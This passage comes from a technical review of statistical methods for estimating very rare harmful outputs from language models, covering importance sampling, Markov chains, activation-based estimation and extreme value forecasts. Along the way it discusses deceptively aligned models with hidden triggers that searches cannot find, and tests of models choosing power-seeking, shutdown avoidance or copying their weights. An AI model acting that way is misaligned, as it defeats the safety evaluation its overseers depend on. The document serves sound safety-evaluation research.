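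The direct estimates were accurate enough to test only part of the range. If the true probability is one in 1,000, then 10,000 samples give about ten hits, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At one in 10,000, they give about one hit. The comparison also left out every query for which direct sampling found nothing. A query with a true probability of one in 100,000 has a 10% chance of producing a hit and staying in the comparison. If it does, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high. Agreement with direct sampling is therefore good evidence down to about one in 1,000, weak evidence near one in 10,000 and almost no evidence below that.

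Some of the published estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4. Evaluators would need 200 billion direct samples to expect a single harmful output, 20 million times as many as the comparison used. Overlooking one harmful output with a probability of one in a billion would make this estimate 200 times too low.

Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, got worse results when they ran this one on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. After averaging five runs, they report errors of 31%, 44% and 129% for queries about disinformation, hate speech and illegal goods. Direct sampling with the same total number of samples would typically have been off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%, because the harmful answers were not especially rare (direct estimates put them at 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%). However, this may not have been a fair test of the method. The substitute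 is meant to give harmful answers more often than the target, but theirs gave them in 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of draws, which is less often than the target for disinformation and hate speech and only slightly more often for illegal goods.

Liu and colleagues also tested a much rarer event, a toxic continuation of a children's story by the small model TinyStories-33M. Direct sampling put its probability at 1.2 in 100,000, based on 13 hits in about a million samples. Importance sampling gave 1.7 in 100,000 on average, which is within the uncertainty, but its runs varied so much that it would have needed about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Liu and colleagues' own method, weighted ensemble, draws only from the target model. At intervals it copies promising partial answers, drops some of the others and adjusts their weights so that the total probability stays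 the same. It was at best about twice as efficient as direct sampling here.

Importance sampling missed harm in one of the same experiments. For another story opening, it was within 3% of the direct estimate for highly toxic continuations. Liu and colleagues then widened the definition to include milder ones and reused the samples. The direct estimate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, but importance sampling gave only 12.1, 58% too low. Weighted ensemble stayed within 15%. The substitute used for importance sampling had been chosen for the narrower definition and rarely produced the milder continuations, so developers who revise their definition of harm after a test would have to choose a new substitute and sample again.

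In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a third group, Pernice and Aranguri, used importance sampling to rank harmful prompts that the model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to tell which prompts would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Importance sampling did worse than their own method, which extrapolates from blends of the target and a less safe model. This is weak evidence about the accuracy of importance sampling, because a good ranking does not require accurate probabilities and because they used the less safe model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

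### Rewording the query

Even an accurate estimate for one query can be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. They then used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of each version. The table gives their estimates for two queries, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

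| Query | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 670 |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 710 |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The zero for Qwen2.5-7B means only that none of the draws counted as harmful.

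Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates favours those that are too high by chance, but direct sampling confirmed the main finding. For 100 of the queries, Angell and colleagues directly sampled 100 answers to each original and 100 to its riskiest rewrite. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% for the originals to 61% for the rewrites with Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% with Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B.

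Some of this effect comes from rewrites that changed the request as well as its wording. One original prompt asked for help using a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. Grok-3's version dropped the trick and asked how to proceed legally. A model might reasonably refuse the original and answer the rewrite. Most of the published examples are closer paraphrases.

Because rewording a query can shift the probability of harm so much, the very low estimates matter less. Suppose users were equally likely to use the original gender query or any of its 25 rewrites, and only the riskiest rewrite led Phi-4 to a harmful answer. The average elicitation probability would be about 6 in 100,000, or 12 million times the estimate for the original wording. Even if the original wording's estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the average would barely change. An evaluator with a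 fixed budget would therefore learn more from testing more wordings than from refining the estimate for one.

### Predicting the worst of the unseen queries

Angell and colleagues then asked whether the estimates for some queries could predict the risk from others. If a share *F* of the tested queries have elicitation probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is

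1 − *F*^*n*

This is the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure, with 1 − *F* in place of *p*. It assumes the new queries are independent draws from the same source as the tested ones.

They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30% as the test set and 70% as a stand-in for deployment, and the predictions matched the results well at several thresholds. This was an easy test because each query had 25 rewrites, so almost every query in the deployment set had at least one other version in the test set. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show how well the method works for new requests. Importance sampling also supplied the probabilities for both sets, so any kind of harm that the substitute missed would be missing from both the predictions and the results.

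The formula also can't give a useful estimate for thresholds above the risk of the riskiest tested query. At those thresholds, *F* is 1, so the predicted chance is zero no matter how many new queries arrive. Estimating the chance there requires extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, on which Jones and colleagues based their forecasts.

### What the method requires

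Building the substitute requires the target model's weights. Developers have these, but outside evaluators of commercial models usually do not. Angell and colleagues suggest that later versions of the method might need only the model's output probabilities and the ability to write the start of its answer.

They tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. They give formulas for reasoning models and conversations but did not test them. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the probability of all the reasoning text. That text may be many times longer than the answer, so small differences between the models compound over more tokens. For a conversation, evaluators also need a simulated user whose replies resemble those of real people.

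### Sampling with a Markov chain

Evaluators can also reach rare outputs without building a substitute. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each new sample is a modification of the last. The chain starts with an ordinary output. At each step, the program cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending and scores the result. It always accepts a new version with a higher score. If the score falls, it accepts the new version with probability

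e^(−*b* × fall in score)

and otherwise keeps the old one. The number *b* sets the strength of the bias. At *b* = 1, the program accepts a fall of two points about 14% of the time. Over many steps, the chain favours high-scoring text while still reflecting what the model tends to write.

The program then removes the bias by reweighting, as in importance sampling. The weight depends only on the score and on one unknown constant for each value of *b*. To find the constants, the program runs chains at ten strengths of bias in each direction and adds a set of unbiased samples. Neighbouring chains produce some of the same scores, so the program can put them all on a common scale. If the scores of two neighbours hardly overlap, the link between them is unreliable, and so is every estimate beyond it.

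The study used TinyStories-8M, a model with only a few million parameters that writes children's stories, and every output continued the same opening about a rhinoceros. The researchers scored the outputs on two properties rather than on harm. One was a readability index based on word and sentence length, since difficult text is a failure for a model meant for children. The other was the probability of the output itself. For comparison, they also drew about 4 million outputs directly, using roughly as many tokens as the chains did.

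The chains reached scores where direct sampling had found nothing, including the one-in-a-hundred-trillion events mentioned earlier, so direct sampling could not confirm those estimates. The researchers instead compared results from the full chains with those from the first half of each. Some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly 100%, and the paper concludes only that they are probably of the right order of magnitude.

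Strongly biased chains also tended to get stuck. One type of hard-to-read output was a very long word that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Almost any new ending lowered its score, so the program kept rejecting changes. A stuck chain can miss other kinds of extreme output, much as a poor substitute can. The researchers ran several chains and discarded results that differed between them, but this check would not detect a kind of output that every chain had missed.

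In its simplest form, the method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could apply it to a commercial model if the provider lets them continue a partial answer. But it needs a score that rises gradually, because a judge that answers only yes or no can't guide the chain until the chain reaches a harmful output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* suggests using a related score, such as a count of words that often appear in unsafe text. That works only if those words become more common as outputs get closer to real harm, and evaluators who have never seen a harmful output from the model have little reason to assume they do.

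## Can a probability be estimated when no failing example is found?

Importance sampling gives an estimate above zero only if at least one of the outputs it draws is harmful. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether evaluators can estimate the probability without such an example. They called this problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property that is too rare to find by random sampling, given the model and an exact description of the inputs it will receive. Two of their methods search for inputs that trigger the rare output. The other two record what happens inside the network on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from it.

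### A benchmark with known answers

To check an estimate, researchers need the true probability, which takes billions of runs to measure when the output is rare. Wu and Hilton therefore used tiny transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a short string of random tokens and always outputs the token it considers most probable. The randomness is therefore all in the input, whereas in the previous section the query was fixed and the output was random.

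They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal digits, Python code and Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. They ran the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution and counted how often the models produced each token. They chose target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. These tokens were harmless and stood in for a rare harmful output. Each estimation method could then run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times.

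Random sampling is nearly useless on that budget. Its chance of producing a target at least once is 48% for the most common targets and about 1 in 15,000 for the rarest. If a target never appears, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.6 in 100,000, which is higher than every true probability in the benchmark.

### Searching for a trigger

Both search methods are forms of importance sampling, applied to inputs instead of outputs. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) estimates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's *logit*, the score the model uses to rank possible next tokens. It then samples each position separately, drawing tokens with higher estimates more often. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target logit, so it can also find tokens that work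 only in combination. If neither method finds a triggering input, the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods use *activations*, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. In these models the last activation is a list of 512 numbers, from which the model computes every token's logit. The better of the two methods is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which works as follows:

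1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record the last activation each time.
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space for which the target token would have the highest logit. If activations followed a normal distribution, the token would be most likely to win near this point.
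4. Split each activation into *a*, its component along that vector, and *b*, everything else.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b* to make *n*² synthetic activations, and take the share in which the target wins as the estimate.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, the same as the number of samples used to compute the true probabilities. The program does not have to check each one, because for any given *b*, the values of *a* that produce the target form a single interval. It can sort the values of *a* once, then look up how many fall inside the interval for each *b*.

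Suppose the target wins only when *a* is unusually high and *b* is unusually favourable, and each happens on one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, each will happen about six or seven times, but probably never on the same input. Recombination produces 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 win, so the estimate is one in 100 million. That is correct if *a* and *b* are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If one high *a* in a hundred comes with a favourable *b*, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is 100 times too low. If the two never occur together, the true probability is zero. In all of these cases the original sample would most likely contain no winning input, so testing it would probably not show which case is true.

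Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simpler baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit for each input, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculates the probability that the gap is zero or less. If the average gap is six standard deviations, the estimated probability is about one in a billion. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, would give one in 3,500 for the same average and standard deviation.

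### Why pursue the weaker method?

Wu and Hilton found that the search methods were more accurate than the activation methods and that both were better than random sampling. They still argued for more work on activation methods, because some triggers are practically impossible to find.

Their example uses SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a model computes SHA-256 and misbehaves only when the first 100 output bits are all zero. No known method finds such an input much faster than trying about 2^100 inputs, so every search would fail and return an estimate of zero. But anyone who can tell that the model computes SHA-256 can treat the output bits as coin flips and estimate the probability at 2^−100, or about one in 10^30, without seeing a failure.

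The practical worry behind this example is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would act on other goals once conditions change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers usually correct bad behaviour through adversarial training, looking for inputs that cause it and training the model to respond differently. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did this work, discusses deceptive alignment as a case where adversarial training might fail. If developers could estimate the probability of the behaviour directly, they could train the model to reduce the estimate. Wu and Hilton show that this approach would include adversarial training as a special case.

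The coin-flip argument fails if the trigger is not random. Suppose the model instead misbehaves when all 256 bits match one particular value, and that value is the hash of a sentence that users send once in a million messages. Treating the bits as coin flips gives an estimate of 2^−256, but the true rate is one in a million. Someone inspecting the value could not tell it from a random one. An estimate based on a network's structure is therefore least reliable when someone has hidden the trigger on purpose.

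Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a more ambitious version of the programme. It aims for an algorithm that calculates the expected value of some property of a network's output from a complete explanation of the network's structure. That explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. In the fully general case, the researchers hope at most to match the accuracy of sampling. A group that included Hilton has since done better than sampling on some problems, including rare events, according to Parulekar and Liu. But those results were for wide, untrained networks with random weights, and for inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

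### Splitting one small probability into larger ones

Parulekar and Liu also work with activations, but use *multilevel splitting* instead of recombination. This method expresses one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, if one in ten activations passes a first threshold on the way to the rare event, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, the probability of passing seven thresholds is one in ten million.

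With a population of 2,000, the estimate for each one-in-ten step has an error of about 7%. Seven such steps multiply to a probability of one in ten million, and if their errors are independent, the error in that product is about 18%. Direct sampling would need about 320 million samples to be that precise.

The hurdles require a score for how close an activation is to the event. Parulekar and Liu use the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, which reaches zero when the two are equal. Their program starts with 2,000 recorded activations. At each step, it discards the 60% with the lowest scores and refills the population with copies of the rest. The highest discarded score is roughly the hurdle for that step, so the program sets the hurdles as it runs. With 40% kept at each step, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 steps.

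Identical copies would add no information, so between rounds the program moves each one through the space of activations in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the current hurdle. The program must also keep the copies in proportion to how often the network would produce such activations, but nobody knows that distribution far from the recorded activations. Parulekar and Liu assume a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom in each whitened direction. Their method, GA-AMLS, therefore estimates the probability of the event under this fitted distribution, and some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

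The choice of tail can have a large effect. In a test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, the chosen distribution gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low. A normal distribution gave 11 such estimates, and a distribution with even heavier tails (three degrees of freedom) gave none. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions. Parulekar and Liu could choose a good tail because they could tune on more common tokens, with probabilities of one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and then check their estimates for the rare tokens against known answers. An evaluator of a real model could do the same tuning but would have no known answers to check against.

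### How to score an estimate of one in a billion

Scoring an estimate by its squared difference from the truth fails at these probabilities because an estimate that is 1,000 times too high can get the same score as one that is only 10% too high. If the true probability is one in a billion and the estimate is one in a million, the squared error is about 10^−12. The squared error is the same if the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate is 1.1 in 100,000.

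Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, it is

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold underestimate has the same loss however rare the event is. Underestimates have a larger loss than overestimates of the same factor. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For 1,000-fold errors, the losses are 992 and 5.9.

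An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, because the formula divides by the estimate. Search methods often return zero, so Wu and Hilton passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve, *ax*^*c* + *b*, before scoring them. The constant *b* turns an estimate of zero into a positive number. But they chose *a*, *b* and *c* to minimise the loss, which requires knowing the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know these in practice.

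Their replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, adds up a cost for every probability level *t* between the truth and the estimate:

∫ from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^−α d*t*

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A higher exponent α penalizes underestimates more relative to overestimates, because it gives more weight to levels near zero, and only underestimates pass through those levels. A separate weight, *q*^(α − 2), makes errors comparable across different degrees of rarity. Without the shift ε, α = 0 gives squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows how much larger the loss is for a tenfold underestimate than for a tenfold overestimate.

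| α | Cost of a tenfold underestimate, relative to a tenfold overestimate | Use suggested by Parulekar and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | Neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 4.8 | Oversight of a product's safety |
| 3 | 100 | Lower end of the range for catastrophic risks |

A loss should also reward an honest report of uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator thinks the true rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The average is about 5 in a million, which predicts the expected number of failures. A *proper* scoring rule gives that average the best expected score, as both squared error and the Itakura–Saito loss do. Squared error on a logarithmic scale instead favors one in ten million, which is 50 times lower. Parulekar and Liu reject it for this reason, but the weight in their own loss brings the problem back. At α = 1.5, the evaluator's best answer is again one in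 ten million. They point out that the weight does not change the best answer when the true rate is known, but an evaluator does not know it. The problem disappears at α = 2, where the weight equals 1.

### The ranking depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu ran all the methods except GLD on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with 256 target tokens for each input distribution. The table gives average losses, where lower is better. Only losses with the same α are comparable.

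| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties, GA-AMLS beats QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, but with the same estimates it loses in all 24 at α = 2.

QLD does well at α = 2 because it overestimates. In 16 of the 24 combinations, its average loss is between 3.1 and 6.2, equivalent to an estimate 60 to 1,300 times too high. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low, and a few such errors make up most of its total loss. Hexadecimal inputs alone account for 93% of its loss on the two-layer model. Neither method is accurate in an everyday sense. Even the lowest average loss in the table for α = 1.5, which is 17, is equivalent to an estimate about 110 times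 too high or too low.

An evaluator who wants to avoid missing a dangerous failure might therefore prefer QLD, but a method can score well by exaggerating every risk. At α = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too high receives a smaller penalty than one ten times too low. A developer with a limited budget for fixing problems would learn little from a list that exaggerated every risk by an unknown factor that large.

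GA-AMLS has its clearest advantage on the rarest targets, while QLD does better on the two- and four-layer models for probabilities above about 5 in 10 million, even with equal penalties. The "true" values for the rarest targets are uncertain, because at a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which gives a typical error of 48%. GA-AMLS also did better among targets with 50 to 200 hits, so this noise does not explain its advantage. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. On the two-layer model, it takes almost seven minutes per token, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD.

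The search methods came last, with average losses of 225 to 707 at α = 1.5 and 84,000 to 538,000 at α = 2. Wu and Hilton had ranked them first, probably in part because the fitted curve replaced the zeros with reasonable guesses. The exact losses of these methods mean little, since the penalty for a zero depends on ε. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the published QLD program, which improved its results.

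Repeating a run does not expose these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets, some chosen because the method had failed on them. Repeated estimates for the same token typically agreed to within about 25%, but the typical error across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and inputs. QLD showed the same pattern with a smaller spread. The error comes from assumptions that every run shares, so an interval based on the variation between runs would be far too narrow.

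### From one token to a harmful answer

All of this evidence concerns a single next token, in models with at most four layers, on strings of unrelated tokens. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their findings hold at modern scale, and they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee. A harder obstacle may be that splitting, like the Markov chains of the previous section, needs a score that rises gradually. Splitting can use the logit as that score when the target is a single token, but there is no logit for a harm such as "usable instructions for making a toxic gas".

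*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a score is hard to construct for whole answers. The ideal score for a partly written answer would be the probability that it ends in the harmful event. Before the first token, that score is the probability evaluators want to estimate. Calculating it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has about 10^47 possible outputs of only ten tokens. Training a second model to predict the score requires examples of the event, but an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about once per billion answers.

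An imperfect score can still be useful if the program splits real text instead of activations. Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method does this, using the target model's internal representations to score how likely unfinished answers are to become harmful. They prove that an inaccurate score makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average. GA-AMLS has no such guarantee for the real input distribution, because of the assumption about tails. But the weighted ensemble, like importance sampling, estimates zero if it never produces a harmful answer.

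Yang and colleagues have gone furthest in checking estimates of very low probabilities for whole outputs. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event often, then use the copy for importance sampling. They guide the training with a smooth stand-in for the event, so they don't need failing examples to start, whereas Angell and colleagues do. They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, comparing their estimates with independently obtained probabilities as low as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Each estimate used 128 samples after training.

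Those events, such as the presence of particular tokens in the output, had to be simple enough for the researchers to establish their true probabilities independently. Estimates can't be checked this way when the harm depends on the meaning of a long answer. Like all importance sampling, the method also doesn't solve the problem of a trigger that no search can find.

Unlike input search, the activation methods QLD and GA-AMLS need only a sample of inputs, so a developer could run them on queries logged from users of an earlier model. Input search requires the exact probability of every input to reweight it, and this can be calculated for strings of random tokens but not for the messages people send to a chatbot. QLD and GA-AMLS would still require a way to recognise harm from a single activation.

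## Can the riskiest test queries predict failures at larger scale?

Even in a test with no failures, some queries come closer to causing one than others. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They need only an estimate of each test query's elicitation probability, not a failing example or access to the model's activations. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which Angell and colleagues also drew on to make predictions about unseen queries.

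### Three kinds of tail

Suppose someone draws *n* independent values from the same distribution and keeps only the largest. The larger *n* is, the larger that value tends to be. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes how it behaves when *n* is large. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction for forecasters, compares it to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many draws tend towards a normal distribution. If the largest value, suitably shifted and rescaled, tends towards any fixed distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families:

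- *Reverse Weibull*, for values with a ceiling, such as numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The largest value creeps up towards the ceiling.
- *Gumbel*, for tails that thin out roughly exponentially. Exponential, normal and lognormal distributions all belong here. With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in *n* adds the same amount to the largest value.
- *Fréchet*, for heavier tails such as the Pareto distribution, which economists use for large fortunes. Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the largest value by the same factor.

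The theorem does not determine which family applies to a particular set of data, and typical values do not reliably show which one does. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives the example of human height, which follows a normal distribution only within two or three standard deviations of the average. Anyone who assumes a normal distribution beyond that range will underestimate how tall the tallest people are and how short the shortest are.

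### From ten queries to a forecast

Elicitation probabilities are awkward to extrapolate directly, because they cannot exceed 1 and may differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability *p* to an *elicitation score*, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and can take any value, so every forecast score corresponds to a valid probability. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half. The method then works as follows:

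1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each of *m* test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Rank the scores. For the *i*-th highest, estimate the *survival probability* *S*, the share of all queries that score higher, as *i*/(*m* + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to *Q*(*n*), the score that one query in *n* exceeds.
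5. Convert that score back to a probability, e^(−e^(−*Q*)).

The ranking formula in step 2 comes from Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who inferred it from a graph in the original paper. For step 4, the survival probability at *Q*(*n*) is 1/*n*, and its logarithm is −log *n*. Putting this into the equation of the line gives −log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore

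*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues print this solution with −*b* instead of +*b*. That must be a mistake, since it contradicts the line above it in their derivation, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version.

Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the top 1-in-100 query and one in 10,000 for the top 1-in-1,000 query. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a line through these two points instead of one fitted to ten. The value of −log *p* falls from 13.8 at the first point to 9.2 at the second, so a tenfold increase in rarity divides it by 1.5. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase does the same. The value is therefore 6.1 at 1 in 10,000 and 4.1 at 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 1.7%. Here *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −19.5, and the formula as printed would give 99.6%.

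Jones and colleagues call this forecast the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The same line also gives the *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, one query in 2.4 billion would produce the target behaviour more than half the time. Averaging the elicitation probability over all queries gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million, which means a 12% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries. About 90% of that failure rate comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 queries would include few, if any, of them.

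These results depend on the assumption that the scores have a Gumbel tail. In the table, the two observed points stay the same and only the assumed tail family changes.

| Tail of the scores | Each tenfold step adds | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Weibull | two-thirds of the previous step | 0.28% | 0.55% |
| Gumbel | the same as the previous step | 1.7% | 6.5% |
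| Fréchet | 1.5 times the previous step | 13% | 60% |

Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel family with an analogy. A language model's average prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computation used to train it. Searching through more queries for the riskiest one is also a form of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This makes the Gumbel family plausible, but the main support for it has to come from experiments.

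The line may also bend within the Gumbel family. If scores followed a normal distribution, a line through the top 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values would overshoot the 1-in-100,000 value, giving one that is exceeded only about once in 500,000 draws.

Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates. By a standard approximation, a slope fitted to ten points in this way has a standard error of about 45%, even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the example, changing the slope by one standard error in either direction, while keeping the 1-in-1,000 point fixed, moves the forecast from 1.7% to 0.5% or 12%.

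### Tests on dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacks the usual training to refuse, wrote 100,000 queries designed to obtain the answer. The researchers dropped queries that already contained the answer's keyword. They then measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, before its training as an assistant, would produce one exact harmful sentence.

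They divided the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which amounts to a lognormal distribution for −log *p*. Ordinary queries largely determine this baseline's forecast for the rarest ones.

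In the best-known result, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all settings, 72% were. The paper's detailed results cover test sizes of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, so they do not include the setting that produced the 86%.

The next table converts the average errors, which the paper reports in powers of ten, into factors.

| Quantity | Typical error, Gumbel line | Typical error, baseline |
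|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 19-fold | 330-fold |

For worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the typical error was 47-fold, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 2,500 or more on average. The true probabilities in this experiment ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude, and large relative errors on the smallest ones don't matter in practice. The average absolute errors were all below 2 percentage points. But a developer looking at a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the 28%.

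The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since the Gumbel line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time. The baseline did so 72% of the time, and usually by more. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel line's typical error by a factor of nearly five, but the baseline's by a factor of only 1.2.

To forecast behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a keyword instead of the whole sentence. They made a forecast only when too few test queries had exceeded the threshold to measure the frequency directly. They drew 1,000 random test sets for each question. Averaging the forecasts from these sets cut the typical error from 6-fold to 2.4-fold, so much of the error in a single forecast came from which queries happened to be in the test set. Averaging hardly improved the baseline, whose main problem was the wrong shape of tail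 and whose error grew with more test data.

The chance of at least one failure was harder to check. The researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000, so the simulation could not include a query riskier than those already in the set. They acknowledge that this slightly understates the risk in the larger deployments.

The experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use because the researchers sampled whole answers. They forecast how risky the worst of up to 10,000 queries would be, with a typical error of about 1.5-fold. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the riskiest test query gave an error of about threefold. In some cases, the deployment set contained a query with an elicitation probability above 50%, but the test set did not. The forecast exceeded 50% in three-quarters of those cases. The paper does not give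 the rate of false alarms, which a developer would need in order to act on such a forecast.

### Tests on misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to harmful choices that a model could make without a malicious user. They wrote 107 two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location. They then generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for a particular product. A prompt might set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a sales or medical assistant. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model would pick the misaligned option under a given prompt.

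The Gumbel line's forecasts for the most dangerous system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller when no test prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The errors in those cases were 14 and 18 points. The two methods performed about equally well when the researchers combined the results of ten questions into one measure. The Gumbel line was much better at forecasting how many system prompts would lead to a misaligned choice, with a typical error of 11-fold, compared with 12,500-fold for the baseline.

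Another experiment tested whether the forecasts could help an evaluator searching for dangerous queries decide whether to spend money on a cheap model that writes many queries or an expensive one that writes fewer. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When one option's riskiest query was more than 100 times riskier than the other's, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

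These experiments do not cover changes in what users ask or forecasts for more than about 1,000 times as many queries. Jones and colleagues expect forecasts for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation, because the graph is logarithmic. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as the longest forecast they checked against fresh queries. A small bend in the line would matter much more over that distance.

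### When the line misses

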